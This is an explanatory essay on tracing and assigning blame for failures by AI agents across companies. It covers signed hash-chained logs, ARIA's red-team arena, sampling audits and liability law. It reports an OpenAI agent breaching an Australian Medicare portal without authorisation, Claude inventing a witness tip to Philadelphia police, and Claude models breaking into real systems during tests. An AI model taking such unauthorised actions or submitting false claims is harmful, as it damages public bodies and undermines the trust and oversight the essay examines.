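Several experiments have put agents in opposing roles, including Anthropic's trial marketplace and the simulated catering contracts. One team controlled the whole set-up in each experiment, so the results are evidence about how models behave in those roles, but not about whether independent companies could find weaknesses in each other's agents.

ARIA plans to open the Scaling Trust Arena, a physical space in the UK where separate teams will bring their own agents to run autonomous organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while red teams will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA promises a prize pool of several million pounds and is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo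 Design. It has published an initial specification and is collecting comments. In its original call for a partner, ARIA planned a launch in the third quarter of 2026, but it now expects to open the Arena in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

ARIA hopes that competition will make secure behaviour a winning strategy, but that will depend on how often the red teams' attacks succeed. Suppose security checks cost a team 5% of its revenue, and a successful attack costs an unprotected team half of its revenue. If attacks hit one unprotected team in 20, the average loss is 2.5%, so teams do better without the checks. The checks pay only if attacks hit more than one unprotected team in ten. Because the Arena's host will set common rules, it will test federated governance more than the open internet.

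### Joining the records of three companies

Testing will miss some failures, and the companies then need to find out what happened. Suppose the sales agent offers 40 chairs but only 14 arrive by 3 July. The wholesaler insists that its agent corrected the figure in time.

Under one possible design, each company records its own agents' messages, tool calls and approvals, and signs these records. A shared identity layer links each key to an agent and its principal, so that a reader can tell that an entry in the buyer's log and one in the wholesaler's log concern the same agent. To make later changes detectable, each entry also feeds into a chain of hashes:

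hₖ = hash(hₖ₋₁, entry k)

If the wholesaler alters its fifth entry, h₅ and every later hash change. The wholesaler could recalculate them all, so it also has to send its latest hash to the other two companies at regular intervals. They can't read the log from the hash, but if the wholesaler later rewrites the log, they can prove it. By comparing the hashes they received, they can also detect whether the wholesaler is keeping two versions of its log.

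Suppose the three logs contain these entries:

| Time | Wholesaler's log | Marketplace's log | Buyer's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Stock system returns 14 | | |
| 10:01 | Agent offers 40 chairs | Relays the offer | Receives the offer |
| 10:04 | Agent sends a correction | Receives the correction | |
| 10:05 | Receives the acceptance | Relays the acceptance | Agent accepts |
| 10:06 | | Relays the correction | Receives it and does nothing |

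The sales agent made the original mistake, the marketplace delayed the correction by two minutes, and the purchasing agent ignored the correction when it arrived. All three contributed, and the dispute is now about how much each should pay.

Without the wholesaler's log, the buyer could still use the signed offer to prove that the sales agent offered 40 chairs. That might be enough for a refund, but it would not show whether the stock system was wrong, the model misread it or somebody told the agent to lie. Nobody outside the wholesaler would therefore know whether the problem was likely to recur. Without the marketplace's log, the correction would appear to leave at 10:04 and arrive at 10:06, but one company's clock could be wrong. Without the buyer's log, nobody could tell whether the purchasing agent read the correction or had permission to cancel.

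A company may benefit from losing a damaging log. The contract could therefore count a missing record against whoever should have kept it, although this would also punish an honest company that lost the record in a disk failure.

Even a complete log can contain false entries, because a signature shows only who stands behind an entry. The wholesaler could sign an entry recording that its stock system returned 40 when it returned a different number. Other companies couldn't check this entry against their own logs, as they could with a message they had exchanged with the wholesaler, because the query took place inside the wholesaler's systems. The hash chain helps a little, because the wholesaler has to write the false entry before it knows that a dispute will arise or what the others have recorded.

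A truthful log may not reveal the cause either. If the sales agent wrote 40 after reading 14, investigators would want to rerun it with parts of its input removed. If it makes this mistake in one run out of 20, a single correct rerun would prove almost nothing, and the wholesaler would have to allow dozens. Schmidt Sciences wants to fund research on tools for tracing failures to particular agents, interactions or delegation chains. The operator of a test environment could measure how well such tools work by planting a known fault, withholding one company's log and counting how often investigators still find the cause.

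### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

The design above assumes that the companies have agreed to cooperate. In two incidents in the summer of 2026, an agent affected a public body that had no such agreement with the agent's developer.

The first involved Services Australia, the government agency that runs a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it turned to the Medicare portal and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and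 created a small test file.

| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing "billions" of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check |
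| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's disclosure in New York reaches Australia |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and then at least 29 more to report it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that compares the public accounts, the company wanted to finish its investigation first and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and its response, and said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). It set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four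 agencies its models accessed*, 2026). On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and OpenAI conceded that it had botched the handling (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

The government gave a similar account of the damage but judged the delay more harshly. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that acting prime minister Richard Marles described the impact as "relatively minor" because the data were aggregated statistics, but called the delay utterly unacceptable.

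Some of the later delay came from the lack of an agreed channel. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and staff then spent days checking whether the flaw was real. Two companies with a contract would normally have named a contact for emergencies. Services Australia could examine its own server, but it depended on OpenAI for the agent's full record, including what the agent did with the data afterwards.

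### Claude's false tip to the police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the case on 9 October as one of several in which Claude models had acted on real websites in unintended ways. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

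Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the notification email went to spam and that neither Anthropic nor the police knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police said nobody had passed the tip on for investigation, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They also said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", according to the headline of Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic described the cases in its report as having minimal real-world impact. It said it had notified each agency involved, and it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

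With a signed agent identity, the police could have seen that the "witness" was a program under test, and Services Australia would have known whom to call in the Medicare case. But neither site required agents to identify themselves, and a tip line that required identification might discourage human witnesses who want to stay anonymous.

In both cases, only the developer had records that tied the act to its agent, and even the developer found them difficult to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The tests therefore depended on a false trust assumption between two organisations.

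Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of these cases. It found the fourth after it began gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, and noticed a set that the first scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further cases as severe as the first four. The false tip came to light less than three weeks after Anthropic published that result, though Anthropic considers it much less serious than a break-in.

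### Who answers for an agent's act?

Current law makes companies responsible for their agents in many ordinary deals. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. So the buyer couldn't escape the chair order just because only its agent had read the terms. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong advice from its chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from defending a damages claim by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

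These rules prevent a company from blaming the agent, but they don't divide the blame between companies. If the sales agent misreports the stock, the wholesaler would probably be liable to the buyer. The wholesaler might be able to recover its loss from the developer of the model, or from the firm that connected the model to the stock system, depending on their contracts and on evidence about the cause. The two public incidents were simpler in this respect, because the developer also ran the agent.

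Criminal law fits these cases less well. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that a person intend the access and know it is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff apparently learned of the breach weeks later, so it isn't clear who would meet that test. Xinhua reports that a government taskforce will examine whether the breach was illegal and whether current laws are adequate.

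Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026). A reporting duty could have shortened the 29 days OpenAI took to report the breach after documenting it. It would have done little to shorten the preceding 54 days, when OpenAI had not noticed the breach, unless it also required companies to monitor their agents.

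### Evidence without full disclosure

Reporting duties apply after something has gone wrong. But before placing an order, the buyer wants evidence that the sales agent rarely misreports stock. The wholesaler's complete logs might provide this evidence, but they would also reveal its customers, its prices and the lowest offers it has accepted.

The wholesaler could show a random sample instead. It would first commit to its full set of records by publishing a hash, and the buyer would then choose which records to open. If a share p of the records contains a visible fault, the chance that a sample of k records misses every fault is about

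(1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 300, the chance of finding no faulty records is about 5%. If the wholesaler has 100,000 records and the 300 sampled are clean, the buyer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are faulty, after checking only 0.3% of them. Sampling works for common mistakes but not for rare, serious ones. If four of 481 million transcripts were faulty, an auditor would have to open more than half to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

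Finding rare failures therefore requires searching all the records. If both companies trusted an auditor with their secrets, the auditor could do this and publish only the result. Alternatively, the wholesaler could run an agreed search program on secure hardware that releases only the number of faults. Schmidt Sciences wants research on a related approach, in which agents use zero-knowledge proofs to demonstrate sensitive properties.

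All of these methods require someone to define a fault precisely enough to search for it. A program can easily compare an offer of 40 chairs with a stock figure of 14, but recognising a misleading hint that more chairs are on the way is much harder. The wholesaler could also leave records out of the set before committing to it, and numbered transactions would not reveal a conversation held outside the numbered system. Omissions can also be accidental, as when Anthropic overlooked a set of its own transcripts in its first scan.
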